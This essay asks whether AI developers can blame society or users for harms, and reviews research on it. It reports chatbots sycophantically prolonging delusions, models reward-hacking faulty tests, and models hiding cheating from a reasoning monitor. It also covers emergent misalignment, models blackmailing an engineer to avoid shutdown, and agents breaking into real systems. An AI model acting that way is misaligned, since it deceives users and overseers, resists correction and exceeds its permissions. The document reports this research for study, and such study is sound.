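A delusional message from the user had by far the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but it soon faded. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest cumulative effect came from the chatbot staying consistent with its own earlier messages, which kept a delusion going after the influence of the user's prompting had worn off. So the defenders are right that users often start delusional exchanges, but the chatbot did much to prolong them.

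This study looked at timing, so something outside the conversation, such as a sleepless week, could have affected both the user's messages and the chatbot's. The participants also volunteered because they felt harmed, so they can't represent chatbot users in general. Cheng's experiments complement this study because they randomly assigned ordinary adults, and they found a milder effect of flattery.

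Another way to separate the user's part from the chatbot's is to keep the user's words and change the model. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions. It had a different model write the next reply to each user message, and another model judge that reply. The table gives the share of replies that were sycophantic and the share that endorsed delusions or made related claims, such as that the chatbot was conscious.

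| Model | Sycophantic | Delusion-related |
|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 62.2% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 35.5% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 21% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.9% | 12.8% |

The original replies make a poor baseline because the researchers had selected those parts of the conversations for their harmful content. GPT-4o wrote most of the originals whose model was known, but it did much better when it answered the same messages again. It is fairer to compare the newer models with GPT-4o's second attempt. GPT-5.4 produced less than a third as many delusion-related replies as GPT-4o did on that attempt, while a version of Grok 4.20 produced them 70 percent of the time. Every model answered the same user messages, so the users can't account for the difference. The difference also counts heavily against the no-choice premise, since some companies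 had evidently found ways to do better.

Low scores in the table don't guarantee a good response. Qwen3.5-9B flattered least but discouraged harm in only 5 percent of the relevant replies, compared with 63 percent for GPT-5.4. Newer or larger models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, expressed or implied a personal bond with the user about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The automatic judge agreed only moderately with people, so small differences between models mean little.

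Moore and colleagues also found that chatbots behaved worse in longer conversations. When 350 more of the earlier messages were included before the same exchange, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. Users wrote some of those extra messages, but a company decides how much of a conversation to feed its model and can limit the conversation's length, as Microsoft did with Bing in 2023.

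## Harmful behavior that copies neither society nor the user

Delusional conversations usually start with something the user said. But AI models have also cheated on tests, resorted to blackmail in experiments and broken into real companies' systems without any user asking them to. The claim that models mirror their users explains little of this behavior, so a defender has to trace it to society, which in practice means the text the models learned from.

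### How training can teach a model to cheat

A single mistake in a test can be enough to cause reward hacking. Suppose that a developer trains a model to write programs, and that each program earns 1 point if it passes every test and 0 if it fails any. One task asks for a program that returns the larger of two numbers. It has three tests:

- For 3 and 5, the program must return 5.
- For 2 and 9, it must return 9.
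- For 4 and 1, it must return 7.

The third test is wrong because the larger number is 4. A correct program therefore gets no point, while a program with the extra line "if the numbers are 4 and 1, return 7" gets the point. The model can learn to write such programs without intending to deceive anyone, because it tries many programs, one with such a line happens to pass, and training makes similar programs more likely.

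In theory, training on scores multiplies the odds of the cheating program by exp(*β*), where *β* is again the strength of the training. A model that cheated once in 1,000 attempts before this training would cheat 13 percent of the time when *β* is 5 and 96 percent when *β* is 10. Sycophancy can grow in the same way, but at least some raters like flattery, while nobody wants a program that gives 7 as the larger of 4 and 1.

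A defender can point out that human programmers also write code just to satisfy a test, so the model may have learned this from them. That could explain the one attempt in 1,000, but the rest of the cheating comes from the developer's scoring. The developer could fix this test but is likely to miss other flawed ones, and punishing the cheating can backfire. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read models' written reasoning to detect cheating. When the researchers also used the monitor's verdicts in training, strongly trained models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid it. So the no-choice premise has some force here, although the developer still chose to train on a score it could not fully check.

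### From insecure code to malice

In emergent misalignment, the harmful behavior goes far beyond what the training rewarded. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and even argued for enslaving humans. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear in control models trained on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational.

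In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI, then replaced the code with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A version of GPT-4o trained only on wrong advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Versions trained on good advice did not become misaligned.

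Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured how often this happens in four open models. They trained each model on subtly harmful advice about one subject, then asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each. The table gives the percentage of answers that another model judged misaligned but coherent.

| Model | Medical advice | Legal advice | Security advice |
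|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

The controls, trained on good advice in the same subjects, never gave more than one misaligned answer in 240. Critics have called this test unrealistic and sensitive to its scoring rules, but different scoring would probably not erase a gap that large.

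Reward hacking can also lead to broader harm. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in November 2025 in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which *Alignment Pretraining* cites as evidence that emergent misalignment can arise in realistic post-training. Wang and colleagues found a milder effect when they trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks. The model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it scored zero on their main test of misalignment.

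### Characters from the training text

*The Persona Selection Model*, by Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), offers the best mirror explanation of these results. To continue a story about a jealous colleague, a model has to predict what that colleague would do. Over billions of pages, it learns to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters, including villains and rogue machines. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the helpful assistant, and this is mostly who people talk to when they use a chatbot.

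This account explains some odd behavior very well. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version of the post, mentions that Claude once promised to deliver snacks to Anthropic's staff in person, wearing "a navy blue blazer and a red tie". A developer probably wouldn't train a chatbot to say this, but people often describe their clothes. Marks and colleagues also started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. The phrase implied that there was a secret but didn't mention paperclips, which are a stock example in writing about AI takeover.

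The account explains emergent misalignment by asking what kind of character would give the answers in the training data. In its simplest form, training works like evidence about who the assistant is:

new odds of a saboteur = old odds × P(answer | saboteur) ÷ P(answer | honest assistant)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model initially assigns a 1 percent chance to the assistant being a saboteur. A saboteur would leave a security hole in 50 percent of its programs, while an honest assistant would leave one by mistake in 5 percent. Each insecure program multiplies the odds that the assistant is a saboteur by 10. Two insecure programs raise the chance to about 50 percent, and four raise it to 99 percent. A saboteur would also lie and threaten people, so the model begins to do that too.

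If the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson, an honest assistant would write it as readily as a saboteur, so the ratio is 1 and the chance that the assistant is a saboteur stays at 1 percent. This explains why training on the educational version of the insecure code did no harm. Real training needs far more than four examples. Marks and colleagues think the evidence does not support a strict version of this view, and they are unsure how much of a chatbot's behavior the persona account explains.

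Some evidence for this comes from the models' internal activity. Wang and colleagues used a tool that separates this activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognizable kind of text. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in ordinary GPT-4o made the model malicious, and weakening it in the misaligned versions removed much of the malice.

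### Supplying a villain and bringing it out

These findings are good evidence for the source premise as an explanation of the villain's character. But the difference between the harmful versions of GPT-4o and the controls came from the later training. The text alone can't explain that difference, because all the versions had been trained on the same text about villains.

Wang and colleagues separated the two causes further with a reasoning model, o3-mini. They let it write its own answers and gave higher scores to the wrong ones, rather than showing it bad answers to imitate. The model still became broadly misaligned, and one version referred in its reasoning to a "bad boy persona". This training provided only scores, which brought out a character that probably came from text the model was trained on earlier.

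Vetter and colleagues tested whether human-written villainous text alone could produce the effect. They identified features that made models malicious when strengthened, then searched a million web pages for the ones that activated these features most. The results included fan pages about villains, stories of domination and a lot of angry opinion writing. The researchers made two sets of training examples from these pages. One paired cleaned-up human text with suitable questions. For the other, GPT-4o mini wrote new questions and answers based on the pages.

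With one set of training settings, the human text made Gemma 3 give misaligned answers 4.6 percent of the time and incoherent answers 32 percent of the time. The model-written examples produced 10.4 percent misaligned answers and fewer than 10 percent incoherent ones. The subject matter also contributed, since model-written examples based on random pages produced only 4.0 percent misaligned answers.

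Training on more text about villains did not reliably make the assistant behave like one. Vetter and colleagues suggest that harmful training examples attach an existing character to the assistant's role. They could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or the model's phrasing made the difference, because nobody had written comparable answers by hand. They also had to search a public collection of web pages instead of the models' own training data, which are not public.

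Whether the no-choice premise holds depends partly on the date. Before Betley's team published its results, a developer could hardly have expected that training a model on insecure code would make it threaten humanity. Developers now know about the risk and have some ways to detect and reduce it. In Wang's experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, a level at which the standard test showed no misalignment. After insecure code had made a model misaligned, training it on just 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment. Wang and colleagues warn that this remedy may not work on other problems.

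### Stories about evil AI

Defenders can point to fiction as a more specific source. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test scenario to avoid being shut down. *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* quotes the company's later explanation that the main cause was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

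In the company's technical post, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded blackmail or had failed to teach the model how to behave in such a situation. They concluded that the second was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while the blackmail test had the model working as an agent with tools. They think that, without suitable training, the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories often go.

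In a related test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had shaped the Claude character more than the model's general picture of AI. The researchers then trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have) and on stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

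Training on better examples of reasoning also helped. Across three tests, training on about 10,000 cases in which the assistant resisted a similar temptation lowered misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. When the answers also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, it fell to about 3 percent. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 no longer misbehaved in these tests, so the company changed the behavior through training even though society's science fiction stayed the same.

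None of this shows what Claude would have done if it had never read about evil machines. *Alignment Pretraining* comes closer, because it trained small models from scratch on different text. Each test question offered an acceptable action and a harmful one that would help an AI gain power or avoid shutdown. The second column covers questions on subjects that the added documents did not address.

| Text about AI in the training data | Harmful choices, main questions | Harmful choices, other questions |
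|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model guessing at random would make the harmful choice half the time, so a rate of 45 percent is not a strong preference for harm. But removing text about AI clearly reduced the rate, which supports the source premise. The filter removed news and research as well as fiction, so the experiment can't show how much science fiction contributed.

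After both models had the same post-training, the one trained on extra documents about bad AI made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary web text, which weakens the case against fiction. The benefit of good examples lasted better. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them made harmful choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. However, the added documents did not prevent later narrow harmful training from causing emergent misalignment.

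### Agents that went too far

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security exercises. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

The user version of the defense applies in part, because the evaluators had asked for an attack on a fictional target and had given the models false information. Anthropic gave a similar explanation in July, saying that Claude apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The company later decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. In the case that most worried Anthropic, which involved Claude Mythos 5, researchers replayed parts of the record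 with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but generally continued until the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic identified biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing a task. People do both, and the training text must contain plenty of examples of people explaining away inconvenient facts. But these models did not behave much like rogue machines from fiction. They stuck to the exercise, did not hide what they had done and, in some cases, tried to stop.

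Training that rewards finishing a task is a more obvious possible cause, but the evidence for it is also incomplete. Anthropic found biased reasoning in records of its training runs, but this reasoning did not become more common as training went on, and the company could not identify a single root cause. More training on good behavior did reduce the problem. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, while two newer models did so in about 30 percent. Anthropic therefore had some control over the behavior even though it could not fully explain it.

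### When the source is another model

An agent may copy something that neither society nor its user wrote. To study this, Vaid gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, like the one above. Vaid told the agents not to write code aimed at particular tests but allowed them to report the fault. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' programs, each labeled accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

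The agents' weights never changed, so they were not learning through training. Vaid considers two explanations. The agents may have learned how to cheat from the record, or they may have inferred from the label that cheating was allowed. Experiments that changed only the label support the second. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. But 68 percent is still high, so the example itself mattered too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

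Vaid compares this with research showing that people break rules more often when they see others do so. The tendency to conform could therefore come from human writing, or from training that rewards agreement. The cheat came from another agent, and the approval from an automatic check. The source premise holds for these only if the "input" includes whatever the developer's system shows the model.

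Agents also cheated before there was anything to copy. In teams that began with an empty record, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Among agents working alone that read this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that began with an empty record and did not see the sentence.

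Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and all of the tasks were programming problems. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. An earlier study by Hu and colleagues found that an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of companies may depend on the experiment. But Vaid's result shows that copying isn't inevitable. People who run a team of agents can also withhold the word "accepted" until a program passes hidden tests.

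It is less clear how much this kind of copying matters outside experiments. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a 2026 case in which bad behavior seems to have spread among agents through a message board. It cautions that the agents probably would not have found the board unless they had already been looking for ways to cheat.

Models can also learn from one another during training. Vetter and colleagues point out that models wrote all the example sets known to cause emergent misalignment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the harmful advice in their own experiments, at researchers' request. They also cite work by Cloud, Le and colleagues showing that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. If the data contain no visible trace of the trait, a developer can hardly say that the second model learned it from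 society.

### How much the mirror account explains

The mirror account works best where a behavior closely matches human text and no later training encouraged it.

| Behavior | How well the mirror account explains it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to wear a blazer, or naming paperclips as a secret goal | Well | The details are familiar from human writing, and training had no apparent reason to reward them |
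| Blackmail in tests | Partly | Stories probably supplied the pattern, but safety training had not covered the situation |
| Emergent misalignment | Partly | Text supplied the villain, and narrow training brought it out |
| Copying a teammate's cheat | Partly | People conform too, but machines supplied the cheat and the approval |
| Recklessness in security exercises | Poorly, on present evidence | It resembles human behavior, but nobody has traced it to the text |
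| Reward hacking learned in training | Hardly at all | The developer's scoring makes a rare trick common |

Resemblance to human behavior is, by itself, weak evidence that a model learned the behavior from human text. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes further failures in test scenarios, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. People do both, so a defender could find a human precedent for either. To show that training text caused the behavior, researchers would have to change the text and see whether the behavior changes, as *Alignment Pretraining* did with writing about AI.

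## Whether reflecting a harm excuses the developer

If researchers traced a harmful behavior back to human writing, the developer would have an explanation for it. To use that explanation as an excuse, the developer would still need the fourth premise, that whoever only passes on a harmful pattern is not responsible for the harm. The fairest way to test this premise is to grant the other three: the pattern came from society, the system copied it exactly, and the developer neither selected it nor could reasonably have kept it out.

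### Three conditions and four parties

"Responsible" can mean that someone deserves blame, owes an explanation, has to pay, or must stop the harm from happening again. The mirror defense is mostly about blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, which concerns only who must legally pay.

Philosophers usually set three conditions for blaming someone. The person must have contributed to the harm by acting or failing to act, must have been able to act differently, and must have known, or been in a position to know, that such a harm might follow. A driver whose recently serviced brakes suddenly fail meets the first condition but not the other two.

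In a hypothetical case, one company develops a language model. A second company uses it to build a tool that ranks job applications, and a store manager uses the tool to decide whom to interview. The tool marks down applicants who write in African American English exactly as much as American employers do on average.

The developer contributed to the harm, since the tool would not work without the developer's model. By assumption, the developer could not keep the prejudice out of the model, but it could still decide whether to offer the model for hiring and what to tell buyers. It could also foresee the problem, at least after Hofmann and colleagues published their findings on dialect in 2024.

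The company that built the tool turned a prejudice in a model into a reason for rejecting people. It had no say in the model's training, but it could have found the fault without knowing anything about it, just by submitting the same application in two dialects and comparing the scores.

The manager's control depended on the working conditions. A manager with plenty of time, the full applications and the authority to overrule the tool has a good deal of control. A manager who must review 400 applications in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and probably won't notice a bias that shows up only when someone compares many of them.

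Society supplied the prejudice, but society as a whole is hard to blame because it includes the rejected applicants. Some members, such as employers who discriminated, do deserve blame. But a person who wrote a bigoted post in 2012 could not have foreseen that it would help train a hiring tool, and had no control over that use. The mirror defense therefore shifts blame from companies, which meet the conditions of foresight and control fairly well, to society, which hardly meets them.

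### Where the excuse comes from

A defender may object that the third premise should also cover the decision to sell the model. In that case, no reasonable step would have prevented the harm, so the developer lacked control and does not deserve blame. But the developer would be just as blameless if the model had invented a prejudice that no reasonable test could have caught, such as one against people whose surnames start with Q. And a developer that could easily have prevented a harm is at fault whether the model copied the harm or invented it. The excuse therefore comes from a lack of control or foresight, and the fourth premise adds nothing to it.

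Copying can matter to the first condition. If the tool replaces a manager who would have rejected the same people, it may not have added any harm. This counts in the developer's favor, but even exact copying can add harm. Suppose that each manager unfairly rejects 40 percent of the qualified applicants who write in the dialect, and that managers at different firms decide independently. The chance that five firms all unfairly reject a given applicant is 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent. If all five use one tool that also rejects 40 percent and gives every firm the same answer, the chance is 40 percent. The average rejection rate has not changed, so the fidelity premise holds, but far more applicants are now rejected by all five firms.

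A blameless developer may still have duties. It is usually the party best able to explain what happened, and once it learns of the fault it can foresee the next case, so an excuse that held for the first harm may not excuse a later one.

Knowing where a bias came from is more useful for fixing it than for excusing it. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided unfair bias into three kinds by origin:

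- **Preexisting bias** comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes.
- **Technical bias** comes from technical limits and decisions. For example, a booking screen that has room for only a few flights gives a large advantage to whichever flights the software ranks first.
- **Emergent bias** appears once people are using a system, perhaps because society has changed or because the users differ from those the designers had in mind.

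The mirror defense covers only preexisting bias, but one product can also have technical and emergent bias. A chatbot might learn a prejudice from web text, exaggerate it because of a low temperature, and then do further damage in a country where nobody had tested it. Friedman and Nissenbaum proposed judging computer systems on freedom from bias as well as reliability, accuracy and efficiency.

### Sharing blame without dividing it

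In the hiring case, the developer can blame the company that built the tool, and that company can blame the manager. Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) calls this the problem of "many hands" and lists it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others are treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) applies the same barriers to machine learning. Musk's remark that Grok was too eager to please is a mild case of blaming the computer, because it treats the result of xAI's instructions as a flaw in Grok's character.

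A person's blame for a harm does not shrink because others contributed to it. Compensation can be divided among contributors, since a victim who lost $90,000 should receive $90,000 in total, however many companies pay. Suppose a pharmacist puts the wrong label on a bottle, and a nurse gives a patient the drug without making a required check. Either of them could have prevented the patient's death. If an investigator later finds that a doctor skipped a check too, that does not make the pharmacist or the nurse any less careless.

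One party's conduct can reduce another's blame by changing what the other knew or could do. If the developer had shown the hiring company false test results, the company would have had less reason to run its own tests. But a user who asks for racist abuse does not reduce what the developer could foresee or control. The developer can still be to blame for building a system that supplies the abuse, even if the user is fully to blame for asking.

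People also make the opposite mistake and blame whoever is nearest to the harm. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) analyzed accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over a system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation. This could easily happen to the manager with 72 seconds per application, or to someone who asked a chatbot an ordinary question and got an abusive answer. A user who spends an hour coaxing a chatbot into saying racist things has far more control and deserves far more blame.

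### A pen, a newspaper and a laser pointer

A pen maker is not to blame for a threatening letter, because the pen does not supply the words, the maker has no contact with it after the sale, and no change to the pen would prevent threatening letters without also preventing harmless ones. The comparison suits AI fairly well when the user writes nearly everything, as when someone asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in an insulting letter. It also partly applies when strangers download a model and alter it, because the developer can no longer monitor or recall it. It fails when the chatbot composes a threatening letter on the company's own computers, where the company could have refused the request.

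X made an argument similar to the pen comparison in January 2026, when users were using Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Its safety team said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, replied that Photoshop does not normally publish what its users make, whereas Grok posted the pictures on X, at about 6,700 an hour according to one analysis. Grok was already labeling images as unsafe for work, so xAI could have used the same detection to block them. Salvaggio adds that companies can rewrite a user's request before it reaches the image generator, so the prompt behind a picture may not be the one the user typed.

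The newspaper analogy is much worse for the mirror defense. A newspaper that repeats a lie about someone is not excused by having quoted the liar exactly, and the same is broadly true in libel law. The lie already existed and the paper did not change it, so the source and fidelity premises both hold. But the paper chose to print the lie, which gave it new readers and made it more believable. The same goes for Grok's repetition of the old slander about Liverpool supporters.

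The newspaper comparison has limits. An editor normally reads a story before printing it, while nobody at an AI company reads a chatbot's reply before the user does. The company is more like a paper that prints every letter it receives unread, whose editor can't say which letter will contain the next libel but can be sure that one will. Libel also requires a false claim about someone. A picture of a female nurse makes no such claim, and the harm of a stereotype comes from thousands of such pictures together. A newspaper may also have a good reason to repeat a lie, such as refuting it, just as a chatbot may have a good reason to summarize a hateful document.

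The best comparison for the user version of the defense is a product with a predictable misuse. Some people aim laser pointers at aircraft, and they deserve blame because they act freely. But a company that sells a beam far stronger than presentations require also deserves blame, because it could expect this misuse and a weaker beam would have served nearly all its customers just as well.

AI companies can predict misuse in the same way. If a chatbot receives 100 million requests a day and one in 100,000 asks for an abusive picture of a real person, the company should expect about 1,000 such requests every day. It can see that it needs a safeguard without knowing who will make them.

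This comparison is weaker when honest and harmful users need the same ability. For example, astronomers use bright lasers to point out stars, and novelists need chatbots that can write convincing villains. The comparison also doesn't justify blaming a company for everything determined people do, because a user who gets past several reasonable safeguards is like someone who buys a weak pointer and installs a stronger laser.

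### What can be said for developers

Defenders can reply that developers cannot foresee every output. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that makers and operators of learning machines are in principle no longer able to predict what the machines will do, so they cannot be morally responsible or liable for it. According to Matthias, society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

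Emergent misalignment shows that a harm can be nobody's fault. A developer that had caused it by accident before researchers described it in 2025 would have deserved little blame.

A developer can know that its system is unpredictable and take precautions for that reason. The owner of an aggressive dog can't predict whom it will bite but still knows to keep it on a leash. The developer also needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not the details. Nobody at xAI could have guessed that Grok would call itself "MechaHitler", but after Tay, any company could expect people to bait a public chatbot into praising Hitler.

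A second reply is that users act freely. If supplying the means always meant sharing the blame, locksmithing teachers would share the blame for their students' burglaries. Adults can reasonably expect others to treat them as responsible for what they ask. This reply is strong when the user wants the harm and has to work to get it, but weak when the user never chose the harm. The accountant Eugene Torres had wanted help with office work, not a delusion. A user's free choice also doesn't protect people whose photographs a stranger gives to Grok.

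The third reply is that social problems need social remedies. Generating more pictures of male nurses will not raise nurses' pay, and a company that removes stereotypes from its model's output may make a real inequality harder to see. These are good reasons for social action, but they don't excuse companies from acting too. A water company that draws from a polluted river did not pollute it, and stopping the factories upstream may take a government, but the company must still filter the water it pipes into people's homes. The reply is more convincing when the available fix would make things worse, as Google's did when Gemini generated pictures of multi-ethnic Nazi soldiers.

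### How descriptions of AI affect blame

These arguments concern whom people ought to blame. Experiments show that the way someone describes an AI system can change whom they do blame.

In 2018, Christie's sold an AI-generated portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, after announcing that it was "not the product of a human mind". The money went to Obvious, the French art collective that had produced the portrait, and none went to Robbie Barrat, the programmer whose code Obvious had apparently reused. For *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) wrote a fictional version of these events, describing the AI to some participants as an artist's tool and to others as an artist in its own right.

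Participants who read about an AI artist assigned more responsibility to the AI and less to the person who had used it. They also assigned more to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, so describing the AI as an agent did not excuse everyone who had made or used it. When participants divided $400,000 in rewards or fines among the people involved, they also shifted money from the person who had used the AI to the technologist.

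Epstein and colleagues also included "the crowd", the people whose work had supplied the training material. The crowd is the experiment's closest match to society in the mirror defense. Participants held it less accountable than any of the other people, whichever description they had read. They might judge a racist chatbot differently from a portrait, but this result is little evidence that people naturally blame the source of the data.

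*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies, mostly about a company that hired almost no women because either a human specialist or an algorithm had given them low ratings. The table gives average responses from four of the studies on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Human specialist | Algorithm |
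|---|---|---|
| Outrage at the discrimination | 73.4 | 61.1 |
| Anger at the company, and support for blaming and punishing it | 59.7 | 54.4 |
| The company's liability for intentional discrimination | 66.6 | 49.1 |
| Outrage at the company | 60.2 | 64.5 |

The first three differences are statistically significant, but the last is not. In that study, participants were more outraged at the company with the algorithm even before they learned of any discrimination. Learning of it then increased their outrage at that company by less than at the other, so they ended up about equally outraged at both.

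All the participants in the liability study were men, and Bigman and colleagues had told them that the lawsuit required proof of intentional prejudice. People can reasonably see less intent in software than in a person, so the result does not show that they would excuse the company from all responsibility.

Participants were less outraged mainly because they thought the algorithm was less prejudiced. In another study, the researchers changed only what participants knew about the programmers. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 5.83 when the algorithm came from a company known for treating women badly, almost the same as the 5.85 for a human who discriminated. It fell to 4.96 when the algorithm came from a company that women had founded and that paid men and women equally. These results may help explain the appeal of the mirror defense, which also presents the makers as free of prejudice,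 but a developer with good intentions can still neglect to test its product.

Among 155 Norwegian technology workers, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger difference between their outrage at human discrimination and their outrage at algorithmic discrimination.

However, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) reported in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* that, across four studies, 1,252 participants thought an algorithm was *more* motivated by sexism than a person who had done the same thing. An average may also hide disagreement about whether machines can deserve blame at all. According to *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), people who think machines can deserve blame assign them as much as they assign the other parties, while those who disagree choose not to blame them.

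*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports the experiments most relevant to the user version of the defense. Participants read about an AI system that stole money by hacking bank accounts. They rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame everyone fully. When the user had told the system to hack the accounts, blame averaged 86.7 for the user and 47.4 for the AI. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen the method, blame averaged 49.7 for the user and 73.7 for the AI.

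Carro and Laganado then added the developer to the story. In the version with a malicious user, the developer's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants blamed the user most but thought the developer was in the best position to foresee the outcome. In the version with an innocent request, the developer had skipped the tests, and participants judged this developer about as harshly as the one that had ignored its test results.

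Mentioning the developer lowered participants' ratings of the user, especially when the request was innocent, but not their ratings of the AI. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user who had asked only for money fell from 49.7 to 28.2, although the user had done nothing differently. So people tend to treat blame as a fixed total to be shared out, even when the rating scales don't require it. Companies that describe their products as a chain of suppliers and components might benefit from this tendency, but the experiment with the divided AI did not include a developer.

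No published experiment appears to have told people that an AI system "mirrors society" and then measured whom they blamed. One study by Bigman and colleagues comes close. It described the same discriminatory algorithm to some participants as humanlike and to others as a mathematical process that extracts useful features from existing data. Outrage did not differ meaningfully between the groups, averaging 51.8 and 52.1. But neither description attributed the discrimination to prejudice in society, and the researchers write that the effect of people's beliefs about technical causes still needs research.

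*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 12,000 metaphors for AI that Americans supplied in 2023 and 2024. About 4 percent compared AI to a mirror or an imitator, and that share fell over time. The study tested whether the metaphors predicted trust in AI and willingness to use it, but not whether they predicted blame. A direct test of blame would show all participants the same harmful output and vary only the company's explanation. One group would read that the output reflected society, another that it reflected the user's request, and a third that training had exaggerated a pattern, while a control group would get no explanation. Participants would then rate separately how much they blamed the developer, the company using the model, the user and society.

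### Who can act at each stage

Even without agreeing on whom to blame for the last harm, people can work out who is able to prevent the next one.

| Stage | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting data | Developer | Change the mix of sources, filter out dangerous details, and publish what the filters remove |
| Training and ratings | Developer | Penalize agreement with false beliefs, test pairs of prompts that differ only in dialect, and look for faults in the scoring |
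| Instructions and features | Developer, or the company building on the model | Test new instructions in hostile conversations, and check pictures before publishing them |
| Choosing a use | The company building on the model, and its customers | Reject unsuitable uses, and give human reviewers enough time and authority to overrule the system |
| Everyday use | User | Avoid asking for abuse, and check important answers |
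| After release | Developer and the company building on the model, with reports from users and researchers | Investigate complaints, correct faults, and withdraw features that cause serious harm |
| Society at large | Governments, employers and schools | Reduce the inequality behind the pattern, and require companies to disclose more |

Describing a model as a mirror draws attention to users and society, and away from the stages of development that companies control. It also leaves out some safety work. For example, searching the training text for old prejudices would not uncover a faulty test that teaches a model to cheat. To find that fault, developers have to check their own scoring and watch for programs that exploit it.

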